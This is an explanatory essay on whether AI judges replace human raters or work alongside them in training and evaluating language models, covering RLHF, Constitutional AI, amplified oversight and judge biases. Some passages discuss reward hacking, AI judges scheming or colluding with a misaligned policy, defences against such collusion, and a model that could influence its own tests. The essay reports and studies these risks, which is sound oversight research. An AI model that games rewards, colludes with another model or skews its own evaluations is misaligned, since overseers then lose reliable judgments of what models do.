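# AI judges and human raters: replacement or human–AI complementarity in amplified oversight

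## What do human raters do, and who expects AI judges to replace them?

Language models learn much of their behaviour from judgments of their answers, and developers also use such judgments to test them. At first most of these judgments came from human raters, people whom developers pay to compare, score or check a model's outputs. Since 2022 a growing share has come from AI judges, which are models that do the same work. AI judges are faster and cheaper than people, and on some tasks they are already more accurate. Developers could let AI judges replace human raters, or they could combine the two so that together they judge more accurately than either does alone. Researchers at Google DeepMind developed the second approach, and researchers call the result complementarity. The choice matters for safety because a model trained on bad judgments learns to do whatever fooled the judge.

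### From one label to a trained model

A rating task can be very small. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes one in which a crowdworker reads a prompt and two model-written answers and marks the better one. Suppose the prompt asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. One answer names an app that does this, and the other declines, explaining that it would invade the neighbour's privacy. A worker told to choose the less harmful answer picks the refusal. The worker submits only that choice, without giving reasons.

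Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that human raters prefer, and it starts from many thousands of such choices. Each one enters a dataset as a preference pair: the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one. The developer then trains a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns a single number, *r(x, y)*. The data contain no such numbers, only choices, so the developer needs a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry formula:

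$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Under this formula, the chance that a rater prefers one answer to the other depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores mean even odds, a lead of one point means about 73 per cent, and a lead of two points about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula gives high probability to the choices that raters made. If the reward model initially scores the wifi app one point above the refusal, the formula gives the worker's choice, the refusal, only a 27 per cent chance, so training raises the refusal's score and lowers the app's.

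The formula limits what the reward model can learn in two ways. Adding ten points to both scores changes nothing, so the model learns which answer is better but not whether either is good. The formula also has no term for the rater, so if half the workers prefer one answer on principle and half prefer the other, the model learns a tie, as it would if all of them had tossed coins.

In the last step, the developer updates the policy, the model it wants to improve. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. No person reads these answers. Bai and colleagues therefore remark that RLHF was already a step towards AI supervision, because the training signal comes from a model trained on human labels collected at an earlier stage.

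Paul Christiano and colleagues published reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017, and by 2022 developers were training chat assistants with it. Direct preference optimisation, from 2023, trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without reinforcement learning. From late 2022 AI judges began to supply some of the labels, an approach called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In one variant, Lee, Phatale and colleagues' *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024) replaced the reward model with a language model that scored each answer from 1 to 10 during training. Where a mechanical check exists, such as a unit test or a known answer, developers can use it as a verifiable reward and need no judge.

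### Four jobs behind one word

People do several jobs in oversight. The word "rater" suggests one of them, labelling outputs, as when a crowdworker compares two answers. That job is the easiest to hand over to AI.

People also have to write the standards that raters apply. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers to prefer refusals that gave reasons over evasive ones. They believe this instruction is why the measured difference in harmlessness between two of their human-trained models was much smaller than in the group's earlier work. In Constitutional AI, a model labels answers using a constitution, a written set of principles, and the researchers wrote 16 principles for judging harmlessness. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) quotes Anthropic's aim of giving models "explicit values determined by a constitution" rather than values implicit in a mass of human labels. Writing the standards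 matters more with AI judges, because one careless rater among hundreds does little damage, while each of the 16 principles steered, on average, more than 11,000 of the experiment's 182,831 AI-labelled comparisons. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way and think a wider group should rewrite them.

People also check AI judges, whose labels have so far been compared mostly with human judgments. Anthropic's researchers wrote and ranked 438 pairs of answers to test their judge, and Lee and colleagues measured how often AI labels agreed with human ones. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) expect this checking to outlast human labelling. A developer that trained its models entirely on AI ratings might still use people to train and evaluate the AI judges.

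Finally, a person or a company decides that a model is fit for release and is held responsible if it is not. Making AI judges more accurate does not transfer this responsibility to them, because a regulator can fine a company and a board can dismiss a manager, but neither can penalize an AI judge in a comparable way.

A developer could therefore stop buying labels and still need people to write principles, test judges and approve releases. Much of the disagreement about "replacing humans" shrinks once people specify which of these jobs they mean.

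### What the developers of AI feedback claim

Bai and colleagues say that their method "partially replaces" RLHF. The AI judge took over labelling for harmlessness, while human raters still labelled for helpfulness and crowdworkers compared the finished models. The researchers call this an extreme test of how little human input could suffice, and say their longer-term goal is "to make human supervision as efficacious as possible". They also suggest that people and AI systems might supervise better together than either could alone, which is the complementarity thesis. For AI supervision to work, they say, the supervisor's ability has to keep pace with that of the model it supervises, and the supervisor has to stay aligned with human intentions. They also warn that more automation could obscure how decisions are made.

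Lee and colleagues, at Google, go further and call RLAIF "a viable alternative to RLHF that does not depend on human annotation". That claim is about training labels for summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. Human evaluators still judged which trained model was better. The researchers also trained on human and AI labels together and saw no gain over human labels alone, though they thought other set-ups might produce one.

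Neither group proposes to do without people in the other jobs. The starkest forecast of replacement comes from Jain and colleagues, who themselves advocate complementarity. They write that if AI alone consistently beats human–AI teams, which they call "the default trajectory", there will be little reason to keep people in most decision-making loops.

### Google DeepMind's 2025 approach

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's main statement on the subject, commits the company to less than that research might suggest. It sets out a plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), specifically AI that at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah, Irpan and colleagues see no fundamental barrier that would keep AI at human level, so they do not rely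 on people alone to supervise it.

Their answer is amplified oversight, also called scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise AI whose work they could not judge well unaided. The goal is for a person's feedback on an output to be as good as if that person had "understood all of the reasons that the AI system produced that output" and had unlimited ability to reflect on the decision. Shah and colleagues imagine a legal contract of several thousand pages, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check. A second AI could point to a few lines where the contract fails its purpose, and a person would then judge only those lines. In debate, a more elaborate version, two copies of a model criticize each other's answers before a human judge. Debate works only if it is easier to refute a lie than to get away with one.

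These are all forms of rater assistance, in which a person decides after seeing AI-made evidence or criticism. In hybrid judgment, which researchers call hybridisation, people and AI judges rate separately, and the developer merges their ratings or chooses between them for each item. Shah and colleagues devote only three paragraphs to complementarity in both forms. They write that a rater with well-designed AI assistance should outperform either the rater or the AI alone. They also warn of over-reliance, where a rater accepts wrong AI help and does worse than without it. They say future research should emphasise complementarity, but they plan to put most of their own effort into debate, and they call the form of human involvement "an open question".

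They also expect human oversight to be too expensive for every action a powerful model takes. Cheaper AI judges would do most of the oversight and ask people for guidance when unsure. In effect, people would supervise a largely automated system. They don't argue that a mixed panel of people and models makes the best judge.

A smaller group inside the company holds that stronger thesis. In the July talk *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers (2024) described looking for situations where raters and AI together rate better than either does alone. Jain and Bridgers (2024) announced complementarity as a goal in a forum post that December, and the October 2025 paper reported a fact-checking task on which a combination of the two beat both raters alone and AI alone.

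### Three reasons for keeping people

The AI judge in that paper was already more accurate overall than the typical human rater. Jain and colleagues argue for keeping human raters even if that gap keeps widening, for reasons that concern the different weaknesses of humans and AI, human values, and trust.

People and models make different mistakes, so an answer that gets past both should be harder to find than one that gets past only the model. This matters because training rewards a policy for any answer the judge scores highly, including answers that exploit the judge's mistakes (reward hacking). AI ability is also uneven, so a judge that is better than people on average may be worse on some kinds of question, and its low confidence may help to identify them. Shah and colleagues similarly say that human reviewers of possible misuse are slow but may be harder to exploit, since universal jailbreaks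 (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests) exist for language models.

This reason for using human raters holds only as long as their strengths last, and Jain and colleagues themselves call complementarity a "moving target". The argument also applies to any checker whose mistakes don't coincide with the judge's, so a differently built model might do the job at a fraction of the cost. People have biases too. Shah and colleagues suspect that raters favour long answers and answers that agree with their views, and a policy can learn to exploit both habits. Whether people add anything therefore has to be measured for each task, and the measurements will need repeating.

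Human values seem to offer a stronger reason to keep human raters. Jain and colleagues argue that people are "definitionally more accurate" than any AI on a set of questions about human preferences, and that a model cannot learn human values once and for all because they keep changing. A commenter on the forum post called Charlie disputed this, writing that people answer differently in different contexts and sometimes disown their answers on reflection. Charlie also argued that a committee of people reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system, so a capable enough AI could predict its decision, and the committee would not need to meet if the prediction were accurate.

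In their reply, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues withdrew the word "accuracy" as misleading and claimed only that people are the source of information about human values, which Charlie accepted. They asked how anyone would know that the AI's prediction was right without consulting actual people, but conceded that further human input could be more limited once a check had shown the prediction to be accurate. The reply is good, though it defends a narrower claim than the original. It justifies having people write standards and check judges, but not having them label answers one at a time.

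The remaining reason is trust. Jain and colleagues warn that more capable AI judges might scheme, or pursue hidden aims, and sabotage the ratings. People can do that too, but institutions have long experience deciding whom to trust and guarding against those who abuse that trust. Shah and colleagues see collusion as the main danger, where a misaligned judge lets a misaligned policy's bad behaviour pass.

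However, a person who distrusts an AI judge can't necessarily catch it misbehaving. A rater who can't follow the work unaided has to rely on AI-generated evidence about it, and a judge capable of sabotage could also choose misleading evidence. Shah and colleagues propose defences that don't need a human rater on each item. A developer can use an earlier, already aligned model as the judge, plant artificial failures in the data to see whether the judge flags them, or paraphrase the policy's outputs before the judge sees them so that hidden signals get lost. Collusion has to be reliable to work, because flagging the policy's bad behaviour even half the time would probably be enough to expose it or train it away. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that these defences can fail, since a judge that can tell planted failures from real ones may pass the test and still collude. Someone trustworthy still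 has to check the judge by designing the tests and reading the results.

### Sampura Research

Jain left Google DeepMind in May 2026 and founded Sampura Research, a nonprofit, with Joshua Jacob, another former Google researcher. The team's system combining humans and AI had beaten AI alone by a modest margin, which discouraged some team members, but Jain thought the work had barely begun. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has given or pledged about $11 million to the venture. Deccan Chronicle's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes the project as "a kind of riposte" to companies that use AI to oversee AI. Sampura plans to build hybrid judges and rank them on a leaderboard against AI-only judges and human reviewers. A hybrid judge might, for instance, call on a person when the AI part is unsure.

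When the founders announced the nonprofit, they said that many scalable oversight researchers recognise the importance of involving people, yet most of the research uses language models in place of human judges. They attributed this partly to cost and speed, and partly to a widespread expectation that people will matter less as AI matches or exceeds them on most tasks. An experiment that substitutes a weak model for the human can test whether a weaker judge can supervise a stronger system, but not whether people notice things that models miss. Jain and Jacob say they are open to the possibility that AI will prove to be the best evaluator of AI.

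## How far has AI feedback replaced human preference labels?

AI feedback has replaced a large part of human preference labelling since 2022, though several of the largest developers still buy human comparisons as well. The first human labels it replaced were those for harmlessness, in Anthropic's Constitutional AI experiment.

### Constitutional AI, step by step

Bai and colleagues started with a model trained from human feedback only to be helpful, so it would also help with harmful requests. They gave it 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of them, and a language model generated the rest.

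In the first stage, the model revised its own answers. After it answered a prompt, the researchers instructed it to identify ways in which the answer was harmful, unethical or illegal, and then to rewrite the answer without those faults. For the wifi request, this turned the answer that named the break-in app into a refusal. The model went through four such rounds per prompt, each using a principle drawn at random from the constitution. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

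The written criticisms contributed little. Many were inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful, and large models did about as well when they revised without criticising first. Bai and colleagues kept the criticism step because it may make the model's reasoning easier to inspect, but that is a weak argument when the criticisms are so often wrong.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate model, acting as the judge, was given the prompt, the answers marked A and B, and one principle. One such principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers used the judge's probabilities for A and B as the label, so a pair could be recorded as 70–30 instead of as a win for one answer. These graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones.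 When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were always close to 0 or 100 per cent, and the researchers had to limit them to between 40 and 60 per cent to stop the trained model from giving extreme answers.

The last stage was ordinary reinforcement learning against a reward model. The researchers trained the reward model on one AI comparison for each harmful prompt and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so AI supplied about 57 per cent of its data. They say they could have mixed human and AI labels for both harm and helpfulness. They left out human harm labels to show that the technique worked without them.

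Crowdworkers then compared the finished models and found the one trained on AI labels less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But the human-trained model was at a disadvantage. Anthropic had collected that model's harm labels earlier, when it asked workers only to choose the less harmful answer, and Bai and colleagues think those labels rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". The workers who compared the finished models had newer instructions to prefer refusals that gave reasons. Part of the AI labels' advantage may therefore have come from a more recent standard rather than better judgment. AI feedback still makes it easier to change standards, because a developer can edit the principles and run the judge again instead of paying people to relabel everything.

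With too much training on AI labels, the model became harsh towards people who asked harmful questions, or ended its replies with stock comfort such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers noticed this by reading the outputs and rewrote some principles to discourage it.

### What Anthropic discloses in 2026

Anthropic has since dropped the list of separate principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is a long document that sets out the company's intentions for its Claude models and the reasons behind them. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models have to understand why they should behave in certain ways to use good judgment in new situations. Claude uses the document to produce training data for later versions, including AI preference labels, which Anthropic's announcement describes as "rankings of possible responses".

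AI has also helped write the standards, though people led the work. The constitution lists "several Claude models" among its authors, and Anthropic sought comments from earlier versions of Claude and from outside experts in law, philosophy and other fields.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that good judgment is harder to predict and evaluate than obedience to clear rules. This also applies to an AI judge that ranks answers under a document that calls for such judgment. Anyone auditing its rankings has to weigh safety, ethics and helpfulness against one another, and two careful auditors may disagree about whether the judge made a mistake.

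AI feedback has not fully replaced human preference labels. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, Anthropic lists reinforcement learning from both human and AI feedback, and includes data-labelling services and paid contractors among its data sources. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, names neither method and describes post-training only as aimed at the values in the constitution. Both cards state that crowdworkers help to improve the models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in the training summary for Anthropic's November models. Anthropic doesn't disclose how many labels come from each source, so outsiders can tell that it still pays for human preferences but not how much they shape its models.

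The February card also reports that Anthropic, under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested it and to analyse the results. The company recognises that a misaligned model could influence its own tests this way, but it did not consider the risk significant for this model.

### Google's test of AI labels against human ones

Lee and colleagues at Google set out to compare human and AI preference labels on equal terms, which Constitutional AI had not done. For each of their three tasks, summaries of Reddit posts and the two kinds of dialogue, they trained one model on existing human labels and another on labels from an AI judge, using otherwise the same procedure. The judge was PaLM 2 Large, a Google model from 2023, and the models they trained were the smallest in the same family. They gave the judge each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, and averaged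 the results because it tended to favour an answer for its position.

Human evaluators then compared both models with a supervised baseline, which was the model before reinforcement learning. For harmless dialogue, they marked each answer as harmful or harmless because many answers were equally safe and hard to rank.

| Task and measure | Baseline | Human labels (RLHF) | AI labels (RLAIF) | Direct AI scoring |
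|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the baseline | – | 73% | 71% | 74% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the baseline | – | 64% | 63% | 66% |
| Harmless dialogue: rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% | – |

The small differences between RLHF and RLAIF on summarisation and helpful dialogue are not statistically significant. When evaluators compared the two models directly, they preferred the RLAIF model 50 per cent of the time for summaries and 52 per cent for helpful dialogue. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling. Developers who want a model people will like therefore have a strong reason to switch to AI labels, since they can get similar results for much less money.

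Direct scoring avoids a weakness of the usual procedure, in which the reward model learns from answers that the policy wrote before training. As the policy changes, its answers look less and less like the ones the reward model knows. To get a score from 1 to 10, Lee and colleagues used the probability *P(i | y, x)* that the judge gave to each score *i* for an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, and took the weighted average:

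$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

A judge that gives equal probability to scores of 7 and 8 would thus give 7.5, which the researchers rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The judge was the smallest version of PaLM 2. With direct scoring, evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline 74 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent when the same model supplied labels for a reward model instead. In helpful dialogue, the judge was the same model as the untrained policy, so the model improved by learning from its own scores.

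Human raters ranked the final outputs, and their labels also shaped the AI judge, because the researchers chose its prompt for each task by how well its choices matched human ones. The study therefore shows that AI labels can replace human labels when the goal is to please human evaluators. It can't show whether the AI judge or the human labelers would catch errors that those evaluators miss. The researchers noticed that the model trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details in its summaries where the model trained on AI labels did not, but a blind check of 70 examples found no significant difference.

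The judge matched human choices on summaries 78 per cent of the time, while human raters agree with one another on that dataset 73 to 77 per cent of the time. These figures may not be directly comparable, because Lee and colleagues tested the judge only on pairs where the human rater had been confident, which are presumably easier.

AI labels most clearly outperformed human labels on harmlessness, where the human labels came from crowdworkers and had been published by Anthropic in 2022. Neither this study nor Constitutional AI tested an AI judge against specialists working from a careful policy. Lee and colleagues themselves say such experts should remain the "gold standard" in medicine, law and employment.

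### Self-rewarding models and rubrics

Meta pursued human and AI labels at the same time. It collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2, its open-weight model of 2023. In January 2024, Meta researchers Yuan, Pang and colleagues published *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, in which they trained a Llama 2 model on its own judgments. The model invented new prompts, wrote four answers to each and scored them on a five-point scale. The researchers paired the best and worst answers to each prompt, trained the model on these preference pairs, and repeated the process with the improved model.

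Over three rounds, the model's win rate against OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo rose from about 10 to 20 per cent, and its scores agreed more often with human rankings. But GPT-4 judged the comparisons, and the average answer more than doubled in length, so some of the gain may reflect an AI judge's bias towards long answers. The process also began with a few thousand examples that people had written and ranked. Meta still bought human labels for Llama 3, later in 2024. Its annotators compared pairs of answers, marked how much better the preferred one was, and could edit that answer to improve it.

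Smaller developers had more reason to switch, since few of them could pay for a million comparisons. UltraFeedback, a public dataset from 2023, contains GPT-4's ratings of about 256,000 answers, and Hugging Face used it to train its Zephyr model without collecting any human preference labels. The Allen Institute for AI used GPT-4o as the judge for Tülu 3 in 2024. Such datasets still depend on human judgment, because OpenAI had trained these judges with human feedback. Developers who use them rely indirectly on labels that OpenAI paid for, and inherit any faults the judges have. Open-weight developers also still use human data. Nvidia released more than 40,000 human-annotated comparisons in 2025 under the name HelpSteer3-Preference.

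More recently, developers have moved from asking which answer is better to asking whether an answer meets a list of criteria, called a rubric. An answer to a question about chest pain might gain points for advising emergency care and lose points for giving a wrong dose. An AI judge checks the answer against each criterion and adds up the points. For OpenAI's HealthBench, a test published in 2025, 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 medical conversations, and a model can apply them to any number of answers.

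In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues (2025) trained models on rubric-based scores and got better results on medical questions than when the judge gave one overall mark. Language models drafted the rubrics, which were worse when the models had no expert reference answers to work from. DeepSeek used a similar method for general tasks in its V3.2 model that December, with a separate rubric for each prompt. With rubrics, experts do their work at an earlier stage, and a mistake there affects every answer the judge scores with that rubric.

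### Training without a judge

In 2025, DeepSeek used verifiable rewards to train R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of its R1 reasoning model, on mathematics, coding and logic problems. The only other reward was for presenting the reasoning in the required format. The training used no human preference labels or worked solutions to imitate, and the model's accuracy on a hard American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

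DeepSeek's researchers said they avoided a learned reward model because long training runs tend to end in reward hacking, and retraining the reward model to prevent this takes computing power and complicates the process. A fixed check on a numerical answer is much harder to exploit.

Automatic checks stop working where no program can recognise a good answer. A model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and code can pass a weak set of tests by treating the tested cases specially. Most advice, writing and conversation has no answer key. DeepSeek distrusted learned judges, but it went back to reward models for tasks outside mathematics and code because the finished R1 model had to be helpful and harmless in ordinary use. It trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers that another DeepSeek model had judged. The company applied these preference rewards only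 in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because longer use led to reward hacking.

Weak-to-strong generalisation keeps the supervisor but allows it to be less capable than the model it trains. The hope is that a strong model already has the relevant knowledge, and that imperfect labels are enough to bring it out. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), with a small model playing the part of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model on the result. They then measured how much of the gap between the two models the larger one had recovered:

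$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model on correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

If a weak model scores 60 per cent, and a strong model scores 90 per cent when trained on correct labels but 75 per cent when trained on the weak model's labels, the strong model has recovered half the gap. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 supervised by a model at the level of GPT-2 recovered close to 80 per cent of the gap once the researchers added a term to the training objective that let it keep its confident answers when they differed from the supervisor's.

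The result was much worse for predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, with simple training on weak labels recovering only about a tenth of the gap. Reward models perform this same task, so the experiment gives little support to the idea that a few poor preference labels are enough. Burns and colleagues also warn that a future model might learn to imitate human errors because it will have read so much human text, whereas their strong model had no such familiarity with the small model's mistakes. The method also still needs labels that reward the right thing, because if supervisors consistently reward answers that merely look good, the strong model may learn to produce those.

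### What developers still buy from people

Some annotators and raters have lost their jobs. Business Insider reported in September 2025 that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had dismissed about 500 generalist annotators while planning a tenfold increase in specialists. The same month, Wired reported that a Google contractor had laid off more than 200 people who rated and improved Google's AI answers. According to Wired, internal documents suggested that the contractor was using raters' work to train a system that could rate answers automatically. If AI labels had simply replaced human work, spending on people should also have fallen.

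Yet the market for expert work grew. Mercor, founded in 2023, recruits lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers with doctorates to evaluate answers and produce training data for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. Its revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting on a financial document. About 91 per cent came from companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents. Mercor paid about two-thirds of its revenue, or some $400 million, to contractors. In November it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion to take AI agent evaluation to businesses outside the AI industry, according to Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation*. The Information's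 *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company also plans an office in Asia to win Chinese model developers as clients.

These figures show that developers pay heavily for human expertise, but not how much of that money goes to judging. An expert might compare two legal arguments, which resembles the old labelling job, but might instead write a rubric for a medical question, or devise a problem hard enough to challenge a current model and supply the answer that a program will check.

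Mercor itself is preparing for less human-feedback work. Dina (2026) reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor bought Deeptune in July. Deeptune builds simulated software in which models practise tasks, and some researchers expect such environments to replace human feedback in certain cases. Mercor forecasts that foundation-model companies will provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, and that most of the rest will come from start-ups and large businesses that need their own AI systems tested. Forecasts in fundraising documents tend to be optimistic, but Mercor does not assume in this one that AI developers' purchases of human judgments will keep their present share of its revenue.

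Developers' spending on human feedback has shifted from routine comparisons towards criteria, problems and checks from specialists. This is closer to replacement for generalists who were paid to choose between two chatbot answers, because the new work mostly goes to specialists such as lawyers and doctors.

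## Where do AI judges and human raters each go wrong?

AI judges have become much better at recognising correct answers since 2024, but their agreement with human preferences has barely improved. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 AI judges from nine developers on three public tests. JudgeBench records which of two answers is objectively correct, MT-Bench records which of two chatbot answers a person preferred or whether they called it a tie, and RewardBench pairs a good answer with a worse one.

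### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement flatters a judge, because two raters who toss coins between two answers still agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the share of items on which the judge and the human agree, and *p_e* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. With two equally common labels, *p_e* is 0.5, so 85 per cent agreement gives (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.70.

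Norman and colleagues report 85 per cent agreement on MT-Bench but a kappa of about 0.48. Their main finding is that raw agreement there overstates every judge's ability by 34 to 41 points, which they attribute to chance agreement among three labels (first answer, second answer, tie). That can't be the whole explanation, because if the three labels were equally common, chance agreement would be a third and 85 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.78.

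The raw agreement figure of 85 per cent leaves out every comparison that a person called a tie, while the kappa of 0.48 uses all three labels. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people 85 per cent of the time without ties and 66 per cent with them. If the three labels were equally common, 66 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.49, almost the same as the newer figure. So about half of the gap between 85 per cent and 0.48 comes from including ties, and the rest from correcting for chance. Reporting kappa is still good advice, but it is wrong to treat 0.48 as the 85 per cent figure corrected for chance.

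### Do the judges or the labels set the limit?

The more important result is in the kappa scores for individual judges:

| Judge | Released | Correct answers (JudgeBench) | Human preferences (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
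| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

From GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6, agreement (kappa) with correct answers rose from 0.31 to 0.88, but agreement with human preferences rose only from 0.45 to 0.49. OpenAI's three models show the same pattern. Llama ranked fifth of 21 at matching human preferences but second from last at recognising correct answers, so choosing a judge by its agreement with people could leave a developer with one that can't check mathematics. The newer models might score higher with full step-by-step reasoning, which Norman and colleagues switched off or limited.

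On MT-Bench, disagreement among human raters leaves AI judges little room to score higher. Zheng and colleagues used 58 raters, mostly graduate students, who agreed with one another 63 to 67 per cent of the time with ties included and about 81 per cent without. At 81 per cent, a perfect judge that always gave the majority's answer would agree with a randomly chosen person between 81 and 89 per cent of the time. The figure would be near 89 if disagreements were occasional slips spread evenly over the questions, and near 81 if they were concentrated in questions that split people evenly. The best judges, at 85 per cent, are already in that range. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured agreement on part of MT-Bench with Krippendorff's alpha, a close relative of kappa, and found 0.48 between people and 0.36 to 0.51 between people and each of 21 judges.

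Clearer standards raise agreement both among people and between people and AI judges. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tested whether chatbots abandon a correct position when a user attacks it. Agreement (kappa) was 0.40 between two people and 0.41 to 0.47 between people and the AI judge. Most disagreements were about cases where the chatbot partly gave in, where the boundary is vague. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), raters checked answers against a written rule, and kappa was higher, at 0.76 between people and 0.71 between people and the judge.

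Noisy human labels don't explain every judge's disagreement with people, though. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared several judges with the same expert majority. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with it 75 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 only 50 per cent, with a kappa of 0.08. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people's scores correlated at 0.97 on average, so human noise could hardly explain why two locally run judges' scores differed from theirs.

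*LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of how people want chatbots to handle advertising, provides the best evidence that AI judges can miss a real human preference. A small model trained on human preference labels predicted new human choices better than a majority vote of eight general-purpose AI judges. It could not have done so if the labels were pure noise, so they must have contained a consistent preference that the judges collectively missed.

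A developer has to test each judge on its own task. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure for deciding when AI may replace human annotators. At least three people and the AI label the same 50 to 100 items. The procedure leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the AI matches the remaining people at least as well as the person left out did, with some allowance for the AI's lower cost. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with at least one prompting method. A pass applies only to that model, prompt and task. The test also measures agreement with the group, so it penalises a judge that is right where most people are wrong.

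### Position, length and self-preference

Some AI judges still favour an answer because of where it appears. Norman and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the share of verdicts for the first answer was from 50 per cent. The gap was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8 for GPT-5.4 and 19 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open-weight model. Qwen also gave the most consistent verdicts when the researchers repeated a question unchanged, so a developer who checked only for consistency would have thought it the most reliable judge.

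Long texts make AI judges' order bias worse. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 gave contradictory verdicts on 56 per cent of pairs in one dataset when the researchers swapped the order. Developers can reduce the bias by running each comparison in both orders and treating contradictory verdicts as ties, as Zheng and colleagues did in 2023, but this doubles the cost and leaves many pairs undecided.

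Studies disagree on whether AI judges favour longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and a judge's verdict, but they used a single prompt and warn against generalising. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test, when judges picked a winner where people had called a tie, they chose the longer answer 69 per cent of the time. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) also found a link with length in stronger models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, they had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.3 places. Some of that gain may be deserved, since a longer medical answer can be more complete. That explanation works less well for the *PRIMEAPE* result, because people had seen no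 difference in quality.

Ansari and colleagues designed their study mainly to measure self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. For each answer, they subtracted the rank its own model gave it from the average rank the other seven gave it. This keeps a model from looking biased merely because it writes good answers. All eight models favoured their own work, by 1.2 places on average and by 2.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The bias persisted when the models' names were hidden and shrank slightly when they were revealed. The models may favour the style and reasoning they would have produced. Doctors have not yet finished their own blind review, so we don't yet know whose ranking was closer to good medicine.

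In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested AI judges on criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a test. GPT-5 gave the correct verdict 97 per cent of the time, but it was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. On HealthBench, whose criteria doctors wrote, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

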